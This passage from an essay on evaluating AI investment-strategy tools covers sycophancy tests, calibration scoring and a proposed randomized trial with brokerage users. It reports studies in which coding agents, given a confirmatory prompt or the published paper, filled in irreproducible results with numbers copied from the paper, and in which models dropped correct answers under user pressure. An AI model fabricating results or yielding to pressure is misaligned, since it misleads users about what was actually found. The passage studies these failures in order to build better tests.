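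A tool should also be able to report that it can't do what the user wants. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, 221 tasks in which an agent reruns the analysis of a published paper. Ten of the tasks are missing data or code, so the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced. A "confirmatory" prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and choose the results closest to the published ones. With this prompt, Codex's overall accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, mainly because it gave up less often. But its accuracy on the irreproducible tasks fell from 90% to 60%, as it filled the gaps with numbers copied from the paper.

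The confirmatory runs differed in more than the prompt, because the agents also had the published paper, while the 62.1% comes from runs without it. With the paper and a neutral prompt, Codex scored 65.4%, so the prompt itself added about 9 points instead of 12. Claude Code's accuracy on the irreproducible tasks fell from 100% to 63% when it received the paper, and was 70% when it also received the confirmatory prompt, so its drop came from seeing the expected answer. With ten tasks and three runs of each, 63% and 70% differ by only two answers.

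An investment version of the test could have a user paste in a newsletter's claim of 40% annual returns and ask the tool to reproduce it with data that leaves out companies that failed. The tool should report that these companies are missing. The test would need many more than ten such requests, with and without the newsletter's figure.

### Pressure with and without evidence

Users will argue with objections, so the tester should too. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this, using four rebuttals of increasing strength: plain disagreement, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. The three models tested, all from 2024, changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in only 14.7%. The rebuttals argued for the right answer whenever the model had started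 with a wrong one, so some of this "sycophancy" may have been a proper response to a good argument.

A test can mislead if the prompts it compares differ in more than one way. SycEval found that models gave in more often when the user's rebuttal came before the model's answer than when it came after. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at the two weakest levels of rebuttal, only the early ones named a specific answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests. A tester would make the same mistake by comparing "I disagree" on one thesis with "I disagree, the backtest is complete" on another, because only the second makes a specific claim.

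The style of pressure seems to matter little for recent models. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models with 13 kinds of pressure over four-turn conversations. Plain repetition swayed the models slightly more than false arguments or emotional appeals. The subject of the conversation mattered far more. With reasoning switched off, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles. They endorsed the user's preferred option in 77% of conversations about personal choices.

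An investment thesis can contain a false margin figure, which is easy to check; a subtle leak in a backtest, which is more like a puzzle; and a decision to risk one's savings on chip shares, which is a personal choice. A single sycophancy score would hide these differences, so the tester should report each kind separately and spend less effort on inventing clever rebuttals.

Yang and colleagues also separated cases where a model gave in from cases where it didn't know the answer. On the hard puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the problem and in 3.5% when they could. They reran two models with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in on any hard puzzle. A firm whose tool drops correct objections should try letting the model think for longer before training it to be stubborn.

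Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure alone, and how often it corrects a wrong one when given good evidence. They then trained four small open models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, one model gave in 33 points less often but also corrected itself about 50 points less often. Training for both goals together helped only partly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly argues for judging such fixes by the useful updating they preserve as well as the sycophancy they remove.

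Suppose a tool objects that a list of stocks leaves out failed companies. In one version of the test, the list is incomplete, but the user replies three times that it is complete. The tool should keep its objection. In the other version, the user uploads the data provider's records, which show that the list includes three companies that later failed. The tool should then withdraw its objection. The tester can create as many cases of the second kind as needed by withholding a file the tool needs and supplying it later.

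The test should present evidence sometimes as the user's claim and sometimes in a document. Ma and colleagues found that all four models corrected themselves less often when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. Average correction rates fell by 7 to 15 points. Some caution is reasonable, since users can be mistaken. But most new evidence in a strategy builder will come from the user, and a tool that discounts it too heavily will fail to correct its own errors.

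### Scoring stated probabilities

A tester can learn more from a tool that attaches a probability to each objection. Suppose the tool from the 200-thesis test also states how likely each thesis is to be flawed, and objects whenever that probability is above 50%.

| Stated probability of a flaw | Theses | Actually flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 70% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
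| 30% | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |

In this calibration table, the tool's probabilities are about right when it objects and too low when it doesn't, so users should trust its objections more than a lack of them.

The Brier score reduces the same results to one number. For each thesis, the tester takes the tool's stated probability that it is flawed, subtracts 1 if it is flawed or 0 if it is sound, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. If the tool states 90%, the square is 0.01 for a flawed thesis and 0.81 for a sound one. The tool's score is 0.178. A tool that always stated 60%, the share of flawed theses in the test, would score 0.24, and one that declared every thesis certainly flawed would score 0.40.

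The tester needs both the Brier score and the table. Correcting every probability in the table to match the actual share would improve the Brier score only from 0.178 to 0.171, so the score barely reflects the tool's overconfidence about theses it lets through. The table would look perfect for a tool that gave 60% every time, even though that tool never distinguished one thesis from another.

Models' stated confidence can be badly off. In the audits by Ulesov and colleagues, when models judged a sound backtest with confidence above 85%, they wrongly called it flawed 35% of the time. Even a tool that is calibrated in the test will overstate the chance of a flaw if real theses are flawed less often. The odds of a flaw were 3 to 2 in the test, but if one real thesis in five is flawed, they are 1 to 4, or six times lower. A stated 90% chance of a flaw, which is odds of 9 to 1, should then drop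 to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Probabilities also let testers grade a partial change in a tool's estimate. If the tool gives an 80% probability that a list leaves out failed companies, and the user supplies a record that is nine times as likely to exist if the list is complete, the odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%. Real evidence rarely comes with an exact ratio, but a tool that stays at 80% or drops to zero has probably given the record too little or too much weight.

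Finally, some of the cases should stay secret. A firm that rewrites its prompt after every run and keeps the best version is data snooping. With 200 theses, the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 14 equally good prompts could look about 11 points better than it is by chance alone.

### A trial with real users

A tool could pass all these tests and still not help anyone, because users might ignore correct objections or respond to them badly. A brokerage could find out whether the tool helps by randomly assigning new users to four groups.

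| Group | What users see before activating a strategy |
|---|---|
| Current product | The chart and the usual disclaimers |
| Button | The same, plus a button that asks for criticism |
| General warning | A warning as long and prominent as an objection, with the same text for everyone |
| Matched objection | A statement of the fault in this strategy, if the tool finds one |

Comparing the last two groups would show whether the content of an objection matters or any interruption has the same effect. For a fair comparison, users should see the general warning only when the tool has found a fault. The tool would run its checks in all four groups and record each fault it finds, whether or not it objects. Researchers could then compare users whose first strategies had the same fault. They should use only the first strategy, since an objection may change what users build next.

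A trial that withholds known faults from some users raises an ethical problem. Withholding them is easier to justify while nobody knows whether objections help, and because current products already do it. The tool's strongest response, declining to automate a strategy that risks money the user can't afford to lose, should apply in every group. All users should receive the objections when the trial ends.

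Researchers can most quickly measure whether users activate a faulty strategy unchanged. They should also measure whether false alarms lead users to abandon sound strategies. The number of versions users try is harder to interpret. Some users might stop revising once they see the count, while others might try 20 more versions until the objection disappears, which would make overfitting worse. Researchers can use the log to tell these two responses apart.

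Researchers could measure concentration as the share of the whole account in its largest holding and in its largest industry. They should also count losses across the whole account, including those from strategies that users abandoned and shares they bought by hand after an objection. Before the trial, they should define a serious loss, such as 20% of the money a user deposited. To see whether objections improve users' judgement, they could ask users to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the strategy will beat its benchmark over the next year, and score the answers the same way as the tool's. Ross and colleagues used a similar scale to measure belief in financial misconceptions.

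Average returns would be a misleading main outcome. Suppose objections persuade users to cut chip shares from 50% of their accounts to 40%, and chip shares then beat the rest of their portfolios by 30 points. The group that saw objections would earn about 3 points less, however good the objections were. A larger trial wouldn't fix this, because all the participants would still be investing in the same year. How concentrated portfolios are and how far they fall are better measures of what the objections changed. Repeating the trial in different markets would make the results on returns more informative.

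The trial would need about 6,500 users in each of its four groups, or 26,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the share of users who leave. Robinhood's more than 150,000 agentic accounts would be enough. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of users who activate a faulty strategy would take only about 1,500 users with faulty strategies in each group, and the difference could appear within weeks. The trial should still run for at least a year, to include users who leave after losing money. Following the accounts for another two years would cost little.

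The brokerage has to host the trial, but it shouldn't control the results because it has a conflict of interest. A university team could design the trial and analyse the data, with a regulator such as the FCA holding a copy of the plan. The contract should let the team publish whatever it finds. The team should also settle its outcome measures and analysis in advance. Powdthavee did this and then found that, contrary to the prediction, investors' enthusiasm didn't weaken the models' fraud warnings. The parts of the trial that need human or AI graders could follow the procedure in Zhang's audit. Zhang committed the scoring rules and analysis code before grading any papers, had a second grader regrade a random fifth of them without seeing the first grades, and logged every later change.
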